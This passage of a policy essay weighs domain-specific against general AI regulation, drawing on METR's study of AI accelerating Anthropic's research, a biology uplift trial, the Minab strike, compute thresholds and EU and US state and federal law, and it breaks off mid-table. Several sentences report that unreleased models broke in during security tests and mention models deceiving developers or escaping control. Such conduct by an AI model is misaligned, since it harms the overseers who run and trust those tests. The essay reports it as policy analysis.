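METR also studied a use of AI that harmed nobody and that no domain regulator covers. From August to October 2026 it examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to AI. If the pace did double, it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help.

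The public evidence is mainly an index of test scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR thought these replies were very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company equally. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work would take 1/2 + 1/24, or 13/24, of the original time, so the company would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

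People still direct the research and use AI mostly as an assistant. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that, by simple extrapolation, AI that improves itself without human help is less than a year away. METR did not go that far. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident. It also acknowledged that its index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would exaggerate the speed-up.

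The models that produced most of the speed-up were unreleased, so a medical or banking regulator had no product to examine. Defenders of domain constraints can answer that research is not a harm, and that domain rules will apply to its results when somebody uses them. The break-ins weaken this answer, since those models did harm before release. Faster progress is also a problem for domain regulators. If the pace doubled, an agency that takes two years to write a rule would finish it after what used to be four years of progress.

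Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the details could help others go faster. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That is a good reason to let outsiders see a developer's records, as Hadfield and Ball and Ramakrishnan each propose in different ways, but it doesn't show that the government should limit the research.

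### Novices in a laboratory

Biology provides some of the best evidence for the domain view. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus. Half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

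Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them most. At one stage, people with AI asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the correct ones, because the models often gave wrong technical information.

The trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues also combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI did better at 21 of the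 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based work from about 5% to more than 17%. The two studies suggest that in 2025 AI helped people answer questions about biology much more than it helped them do biology. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the hard parts of making a bioweapon are physical and that advice adds little risk. If they are right, controls on laboratories and biological materials will achieve more than limits on models.

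Someone who wants general constraints would object that the trial used models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of December 2026, and that better models may give fewer wrong answers. The participants were also beginners, and a trained biologist might know which advice to trust. Even a modest benefit can matter if the harm is large enough. Raising a 5% success rate by a factor of 1.4 gives 7%, or two more successes for every hundred people who try. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn novices into capable virologists, but it does not show how much later models would help experts.

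### The strike on Minab

The gravest example supporting the domain view is military. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, a strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the American company Palantir, had helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, based on accounts from US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

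If those reports are right, the main failures were in how people used the system. Rules for choosing targets might have brought the intelligence up to date or made someone heed a warning, which a limit on training large models would not have done. Such rules could require recent evidence about each building, a second check on any site near a school, and enough time for a person to do both. Requiring a human to make the final decision achieves little if that person has only a minute to make it. At 1,000 targets a day, a new one comes up every 86 seconds on average. If a proper review takes half an hour, each day's targets need 500 hours of work, so about 21 people would have to be reviewing at any moment.

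The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Dario Amodei had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Until investigators publish what the system recommended and how its users responded, outsiders cannot tell how much the software was to blame.

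Supporters of general constraints can also cite Amodei's reply. His company had supplied a general-purpose model that might have contributed to the deaths of about 120 children, and months later he did not know whether it had. A duty to keep records that connect a model to its most serious uses would help investigators in any domain. Over-reliance also occurs outside war, and the crew of the *Royal Majesty* relied too heavily on much simpler equipment. But the remedies, such as training, staffing and time to think, depend heavily on the job, and the people who run military operations are better placed to provide them than the company that trained the model.

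## Whether general limits can be defined and enforced

Someone can accept that advanced AI poses a general risk and still oppose general constraints, because they think the constraints would cover the wrong systems or be impossible to enforce. In AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan take roughly this view of restrictions on releasing models. These practical objections are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe, though several also apply to constraints on particular domains.

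### Artificial intelligence or any software

The Stanford panel thought AI was too vague a category to regulate. Joshua Ellul, a computer scientist at the University of Malta, responds to the same problem differently in *Should we regulate Artificial Intelligence or some uses of software?* (2022). He argues that where a use needs rules, the rules should cover all the software involved.

Ellul's main example is a bank's lending software. Suppose a law requires lenders to check AI tools for discrimination. A lender could replace its trained model with a hand-written formula that takes 20 points off for certain postcodes. Most definitions of AI would exclude the formula, but people in those postcodes would be no better off. In a footnote, he asks whether a human loan officer should face the same scrutiny.

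Defining AI by its features doesn't solve the problem. The European Union's draft law of 2021 mentioned opacity, complexity, dependence on data and autonomous behaviour. Ellul points out that developers make some ordinary software opaque to protect privacy or trade secrets, and that large networks of ordinary programs can behave in ways nobody planned. He also imagines a quantum computer that solves a problem by trying every possible answer. Few people would call that AI, but it could replace some AI systems.

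Ellul doesn't want to regulate all software and, like Ng, compares software to motors. Governments regulate aviation rather than motors in general, since a law on motors would also cover the ones in wristwatches. He leaves open whether one technology law should list the uses it covers, or whether the laws for individual fields, such as aviation and banking, should each refer to a shared set of technical rules. The second approach would spare harmless software, but legislators would have to amend many more laws.

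This argument is convincing for loans, where the harm is the same whatever technique the bank uses. It matters much less for a rule that developers must protect frontier models from theft, because that rule only needs a test that identifies a few very expensive systems, which developers train deliberately.

### Counting operations

The usual test is a compute threshold. The unit is a single addition or multiplication, called a floating-point operation, and the standard estimate of the total for a language model is

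C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For each parameter and token, the computer does about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about

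6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the presumption would not apply to this model. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same text would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the presumption would apply.

A developer can calculate how much computation training will use before it starts, when there is no model to test. But computation is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, because better methods keep reducing the amount that a given ability requires. If that amount fell each year to a third of the previous year's, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, far below the threshold.

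Developers can also increase a model's abilities in ways the threshold misses. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Epoch AI, a research group, notes that the student can gain more ability per operation this way, and that the usual counts overlook this. Developers can also train an existing model further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the typical cost of doing so at less than 1% of the cost of the original training.

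Developers can also use more computation each time the model answers. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a program can recognise a correct solution. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, without any extra training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites an estimate that running models takes about four times as much computation as training them. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every threshold it reviewed counted only training computation.

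A threshold can also err by covering too many models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it. The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

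A legislature could make the threshold relative, for instance by covering any model that used at least a tenth as much computation as the largest model so far. The list of covered models would stay short, but a model that was dangerous in 2026 might drop off it by 2028 without having become any safer. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses other possible criteria, including measured capabilities and the setting in which people use a model. Capabilities are closer than computation to what legislators care about, but someone has to test the model for them first.

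How much these faults matter depends on what happens to a developer whose model exceeds the threshold. If the developer only has to notify the government, mistakenly including a harmless model creates some paperwork. If it needs a licence, the same mistake could delay a useful product for months. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends thresholds as one of the best available ways to decide which models to examine more closely. That is a good argument for using them to select models for review, but it wouldn't justify banning a model because of its operation count.

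The economist Robin Hanson thinks the deeper problem is that any such regime would keep growing. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, published on Overcoming Bias, he estimates that the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, a rate close to Ball's estimate for AI capabilities. A regulator that wanted to keep supervising everyone with AI that capable would have to cover more companies and countries every year. Hanson also sees no natural line between AI and other software, so he fears the regulator would eventually supervise most computing.

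He considers limiting only the most powerful systems at any time, which might work if stronger systems could keep weaker ones in check. But if the rules held the leaders back, others would catch up and the regulator would have to cover them too. This is a serious objection to a long freeze on AI capabilities, but a much weaker one to security and reporting duties that let the leaders keep advancing.

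### Models that nobody can recall

John deVadoss argued in IEEE Spectrum in February 2026 that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it, and that licensing models in the United States would conflict with free-speech law.

The first point is true of a model that anyone can download, but not of one that stays on the developer's computers and that people use by sending requests. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

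So the government could enforce a limit, but it had not defined one. Ball complained at the time, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, that not even the officials who gave permission knew what a developer had to do to get it.

Downloadable models are hard to recall, which is also a reason to examine them before publication. A law passed afterwards could still bind companies that offer the model as a service, but not someone who runs a copy at home.

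The free-speech objection depends on the kind of limit. American courts have held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. According to an article in Lawfare, a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned the US government that courts might apply this reasoning to export controls on publishing a model's weights. Another Lawfare article treats the Supreme Court's NetChoice decision, on how social media companies moderate posts, as a warning to legislators who want to regulate AI models.

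There are precedents on the other side. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that code was speech but upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A model's numbers seem more like such a program than like an essay, since hardly anyone could learn anything by reading them. Nobody can be sure how the Supreme Court would rule, but a duty to protect a model from theft, or to isolate a test machine from the internet, doesn't stop anyone from publishing.

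### Koonin's three obstacles

Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, thinks the phrase "regulate AI" confuses two projects. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) thinks rules for using AI in hiring, lending or medicine are feasible, and notes that governments have already begun to make them. He doesn't think governments can hold back the development of more capable AI around the world, for three reasons.

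The first is verification. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs uranium or plutonium and large plants that satellites can see. A biological weapons programme is easier to hide, but companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, and a country might reveal its programme by vaccinating its own people. Koonin thinks inspectors would have nothing comparable to rely on for AI. The chips are on sale, the methods are public, and from outside, a data centre that trains a model looks like one that forecasts the weather. He even suggests that a bedroom could serve as a laboratory.

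His second reason is self-interest. Based on the history of climate treaties, he thinks countries keep agreements while compliance is easy and abandon them when it becomes burdensome. AI brings military as well as economic advantages, so countries would be more tempted to cheat. Democracies might comply openly while authoritarian states cheated in secret.

The third reason is that AI is useful. Few voters mind that their country never built nuclear weapons, but doctors, farmers and programmers would notice if a treaty deprived them of better tools. Koonin doubts that any government could resist pressure from them for long.

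He seems to exaggerate the first obstacle. If one advanced chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it would take about 7,900 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. A developer that wanted to finish in a month would need about 100,000 chips and the electricity to run them. Nobody could run that many chips in a bedroom, or rent them with a credit card without the cloud company noticing.

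Koonin's own example of a model that could pass unnoticed has 70 billion parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens of text would take a thousand of these chips about six months. A company could plausibly hide that among ordinary work, but the model would be well below the frontier. His argument will become stronger if smaller training runs become enough to produce dangerous abilities. Even when a data centre is giant, people outside it can't tell what its chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examines whether checks built into the hardware could help, and warns that a scheme that doesn't account for determined cheats may only create a false sense of security.

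Koonin points out that a company that disliked its supervisors could also move abroad. But it would still want customers at home. Australia, where none of the leading laboratories has its headquarters, announced in November 2026 that frontier companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee wants evaluators to work inside the laboratories, and suggests that companies training models overseas could meet the requirement through a network of national safety institutes. These are still proposals. The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* argues that smaller democracies are gaining the leverage to set such terms. But market access gives them no leverage over a foreign military laboratory or a developer that gives its model away.

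Koonin is more open to general constraints in his recommendations than in his diagnosis. He would require frontier laboratories in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to show these records in confidence to a government body. He sees merit in supervisors who work like bank examiners and can demand changes before a problem becomes a crisis. These duties would apply whatever people used the models for. He opposes requiring approval before release, or pretending that American rules can restrain the rest of the world.

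He also favours narrow international agreements on a few uses, such as designing biological weapons or attacking the systems that control nuclear weapons. But the first obstacle he identifies applies here too. If an inspector can't tell from outside whether a data centre is training a model, they can't tell whether it is designing a virus. Koonin's best precedent is the screening of DNA orders, which works because somebody eventually has to make something physical. An agreement on cyberattacks would have no such checkpoint, because they don't require making anything physical.

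### The case from venture capital

Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objects to regulating AI development, mainly on behalf of small companies. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), he argues that governments have traditionally regulated how people use a technology, not how others make it. Nobody had to meet special rules to build with the internet's basic protocols, and courts punish an attack with a hammer without a separate law on making hammers.

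Like Sacks, Perault thinks rules on development would hurt startups much more than large companies. He expects the rules to leave consumers with fewer products to choose from and give them no direct protection from crimes such as fraud. He would rather train prosecutors and help agencies share what they know.

The firm manages funds that invest in technology companies, and rules that raised those companies' costs could reduce the funds' returns. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen also created Leading the Future, an organisation that has spent heavily on lobbying against AI regulation, according to Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator*. These interests don't make Perault wrong, just as Anthropic's didn't make Amodei wrong.

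His history is selective, since governments do regulate how companies make medicines and aircraft, partly because passengers can't inspect the engine. His point about startups is stronger, but its importance depends on the threshold. If the chip in the earlier example costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, and a company that can afford this can also afford lawyers. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup might manage, so his objection applies more strongly to the lower European threshold.

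Perault's reliance on existing laws also does little about break-ins during tests, where there may be no criminal to prosecute.

### Domain rules under the same test

Domain limits are also hard to define, because somebody has to decide which domain a product belongs to. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* mentions a lawsuit over the death by suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had heavily used a role-playing chatbot made by Character.ai. The company and Google agreed to settle the lawsuit in January 2026. A role-playing chatbot is not obviously a medical device, a toy or a counselling service, so each regulator could reasonably assume that another was responsible for it. The article describes current rules as a patchwork and proposes starting from interests that any AI system might threaten, such as privacy and safety.

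Ramzanali and Lenhart call the wider problem "regulatory debt", meaning that governments keep stretching laws written for other industries to cover new technology. They think rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary but would leave most of the problem unsolved, because AI also depends on cloud computing, search engines and trade in personal data, which Congress never properly regulated. They want a new expert agency whose work would include both safety testing and competition.

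Jurisdiction limits domain rules too. A banking regulator can inspect a bank in its own country, but a fraudster abroad who runs a downloaded model is as far out of its reach as a foreign laboratory. Koonin calls rules on use feasible, but his examples are mostly businesses and public bodies that regulators can find and penalize.

Agents add a further difficulty because a single task can cross several domains. An agent asked to sort out someone's sick leave might read their medical records, write to their employer, file an insurance claim and move money to cover the rent. Several regulators could each approve the step in their own domain without any of them considering whether the agent should carry medical details from the doctor's system to the employer's. The Australian government proposed its AI safety regulator after an agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov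 proposes AI safety regulator*.

Testing agents in advance is hard for any regulator. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that tests before release would have to cover every task, tool and setting, including tools not yet invented. It recommends continuous evaluation in real use instead.

### Whether rules on use intrude more

Some people think rules on use intrude more than rules on models, even though they sound milder. Samuel Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in 2024 that rules on use often cover far more activity than a rule about the technology itself. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, arguing that a government that regulates uses has to check what everybody is doing and make them all file paperwork, which naturally leads to universal surveillance. Regulating the technology instead, he argued, lets the laboratory deal with the rules and leaves everyone else free.

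Dean Ball quoted them both in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* and called their view a serious misunderstanding. He thought they had overlooked the option he prefers, which is to regulate conduct, as laws against fraud do.

His example was GPT-4o. OpenAI had just shown that this new model could guess a person's mood through a phone camera. The European Union's AI Act forbids using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Ball asked whether ChatGPT had therefore become illegal in European offices. People may lawfully guess a colleague's mood from their face, so he saw no obvious reason to forbid a machine to do it.

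Hammond replied in the comments that this proved his point, because Ball had shown how far a rule on use could reach. He agreed that rules on conduct would be better, but said they were still broader than a compute threshold and were no argument against using such a threshold to identify frontier laboratories.

Hammond has the stronger argument. The model can't distinguish whether a face on the screen belongs to a friend in a park or a colleague in a meeting, so OpenAI could comply fully only by removing the feature for everyone. If it keeps the feature, every employer and school becomes responsible for compliance. The R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation* similarly criticizes Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which placed compliance duties on businesses that use AI as well as on developers.

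But Ball is right that governments can punish harmful conduct without supervising everybody. Mowshowitz's promise that rules for frontier laboratories would leave everyone else free is too optimistic, because those rules wouldn't stop a bank from discriminating, so the rules for banks would have to stay. Ball's comparison with people, though, ignores scale. A legislature could sensibly ban a camera that records the mood of 5,000 employees every minute and still let a manager notice that somebody looks unhappy.

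### When a weak rule makes products less safe

In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (December 2026), Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute argues for rules covering both frontier models and the industries that use AI. She considers managing risk in those industries as important as managing it in frontier models, because AI applications are already spreading and bring vulnerabilities with them. She thinks the developers of frontier models can't manage the risk alone and shouldn't be expected to.

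A mathematical model gives a separate reason for regulating both levels. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, imagine two companies. A general developer builds an AI model, and an application developer adapts it for one domain. In the simplest version, with all costs and prices set to 1, events happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both companies.
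2. The companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The general developer makes the model safe to level β₀, at a cost of β₀².
4. The application developer raises safety to β₁, at a cost of (β₁ − β₀)².
5. The product earns revenue of β₁, because customers pay more for a safer product.

Either company can also refuse to take part, and then both earn nothing.

Suppose the two companies share the revenue equally and there is no floor. Each gets half of every extra unit of revenue, so it adds safety until the next unit would cost it more than half a unit, which happens at 0.25. The product's safety is therefore 0.5, and each company makes 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

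Now suppose the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.49 for the application developer only, which is below the product's current level. The general developer can then invest nothing and leave the application developer to reach 0.49 alone. That would cost the application developer 0.49² = 0.2401, slightly less than its 0.245 share of the revenue, so it would stay in business. The general developer would collect 0.245 without spending anything, which is better than 0.1875. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls to 0.49.

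| | No floor | Floor of 0.49 for the application developer | Floors of 0.5 for the general developer and 1 for the application developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the general developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety of the product | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| General developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Application developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 | 0.25 |

The loss can be larger. If the companies split the revenue equally, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a floor of 0.4 would lower it by a fifth. Laufer and colleagues prove that, however the companies divide the revenue, some floor below the unregulated level lowers safety, provided that each company gets a share and costs rise with the square of the safety added. In their 0.49 example, safety still falls when the companies choose the split that maximises their joint profit. Laufer and colleagues also simulated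 three application developers, each in a different domain, using a model that included performance as well as safety. A floor for the application developers alone made the products less safe in two of the three domains.

A floor at or above the unregulated level can't have this effect, so the result is a warning about weak domain constraints that stand alone and doesn't count against strict ones.

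With suitable floors for both companies, the product becomes safer and both make more money, as the last column shows. They can't achieve this by agreement, because once the general developer has spent its share, the application developer does better by spending less than it promised. The floors make the bargain binding on both. Laufer and colleagues suggest this might help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation, a more charitable explanation than Sacks's charge of regulatory capture.

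The model assumes that a regulator can measure safety as a single number, which nobody can yet do for general-purpose AI. It also assumes that customers pay for safety. That is plausible for a lending tool, because a bank loses money on bad decisions. It is much less plausible for phishing, where the victim is usually not a customer of the company that sold the AI. If customers paid nothing for safety, neither company would invest in it without a rule, and a weak floor could not make the product less safe.

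## How laws have divided the task so far

The European Union now has rules for both companies that build general-purpose AI and companies that apply it, the two levels in Laufer and colleagues' model. It originally set out to regulate only applications. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the duties on an AI system depended on the purpose its maker intended. In 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the commissioner in charge of digital policy, still described the Act as a law about the uses of AI, although by then it had a chapter on models.

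### The European Union's tiers

The Act bans a short list of practices outright, such as inferring emotions at work or school. The next tier covers high-risk uses, and Euronews (2025) gives the examples of analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications. This tier also includes AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the training data, keep records and enable human oversight. A third group of uses is subject only to transparency duties, so a chatbot's users must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine. Most other uses have almost no new duties.

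This scheme had no obvious place for a model without a set purpose. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during the negotiations, and the European Parliament then asked for duties on the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy argued for voluntary codes instead. The compromise of December 2023 has two layers. Under the first, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models can skip most of the documentation.

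The second layer is for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must also test the models (including by attacking them), reduce any systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that it doesn't belong in this group, and the Commission can add a model that is below it.

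In 2026 the EU delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, which were due to apply from August that year. Cooley, a law firm, dates the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to July 27. According to Leaseurope (2026), the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems inside products. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies the technical standards they need before they have to comply.

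The duties on models kept their original dates. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office could enforce these duties from August 2, 2026, and Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that the amendments would not change that date. The Omnibus also added two banned practices to the original eight, effective December 2, 2026.

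The Act began as a way to regulate uses of AI, but in December 2026 it binds the developers of large models more fully than it binds most of the high-risk uses it was written for. A bank that scores loans with AI must still obey older laws on credit and discrimination, but the Act's own requirements don't begin for another year. Rules on use cover far more companies than rules on models do, and each kind of use needs its own standards, so the delay does not prove that rules on use are unworkable.

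The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not govern a targeting system like the one involved at Minab. It also excludes most research and testing before a model reaches the market. Developers of systemic-risk models must still consider risks that arise from development, but a laboratory that never puts its model on the market could escape that duty.

Little is known yet about the effect of the AI Office's powers over models, which it has had for four months. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €300 million.

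### California and New York

California's legislators targeted AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

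AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The count of operations includes further training, but the developer must have used that much computation itself, so someone who uses little computation to retrain a downloaded model is not covered.

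All frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. About every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of the risks from using their models internally.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Testers can look for each of the three, which avoids the trouble with Arbel, Tokson and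 Lin's very long list of risks.

The events of 2026 exposed a gap in SB 53. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-ins during security tests injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The companies therefore seem to have had no duty under SB 53 to report them, unless a model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

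New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 because Governor Kathy Hochul cut back the stricter version that the legislature passed in June 2025. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes how she did so after pressure from the technology industry. An amendment in March 2026 replaced the full text, and the new version will take effect on January 1, 2027. It keeps the $500 million revenue test and the published safety plans. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* lists the main differences from earlier drafts and notes that the final law does not require outside audits. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must help pay for oversight.

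Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, add that a new state office can write detailed rules. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, so New York's approach is close to the comparison Ball and Ramakrishnan drew between AI companies and banks. The penalties are much smaller than Europe's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the cap at $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion.

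Nobody can say yet whether either law has made AI safer. RAISE has not taken effect, and California's first public summary of reported incidents isn't due until January 2027. That summary will combine the reports and leave out names. Many of the largest developers published safety plans voluntarily before SB 53, so the existence of a plan is not by itself an effect of the law. But SB 53 did make it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own plan.

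### Colorado's law on decisions about people

Colorado's 2024 AI Act instead applied to systems of any size that played a substantial part in "consequential decisions", such as whether somebody gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. A business that used such a system would have had to assess the system's effects every year, tell people that AI was involved, explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

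None of this ever applied, because legislators postponed the start to June 30, 2026 and then rewrote the law before that date. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on May 14 the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, while lawsuits from Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department were pending. EPIC complained that the new version drops many of the safety and testing requirements.

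Colorado's experience partly supports Samuel Hammond's argument that rules on use reach further than rules on models. The 2024 Act was hard to keep because it covered so many businesses, and so had many more opponents than a law about a handful of developers would have had. The Act's political difficulties don't show that assessments would have failed to reduce discrimination, because no business ever had to carry one out under the Act.

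### Federal action in 2026

At the start of 2026, the Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI. An executive order in December 2025 had set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state laws. In February the White House wrote to a Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill for frontier developers that used the same computation and revenue tests as California's. The bill had cleared a committee without dissent but died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

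On March 20 the White House sent Congress a framework for legislation that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The framework focused on uses of AI. It would leave applications to each sector's existing regulators and create no new federal body to make AI rules. But the administration did not support all domain-specific limits, since it had also gone to court against Colorado's.

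In June the Trump administration moved towards general constraints. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require a licence. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until July 1.

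In both cases the government regulated the model itself, at or just after release, regardless of its intended use. Export controls are an odd tool for this, because they exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. The known effect is that two models were unavailable for 19 days. Outsiders can't judge whether this prevented any harm, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

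The government also limits AI through hardware. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule on November 16 to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A chip control is about as general as a limit can be, because it affects a hospital's model as much as an army's. But this limit depends on the customer, and American companies can buy the same chips freely.

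### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. The leading bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. It divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below. The bill's financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
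|---|---|---|
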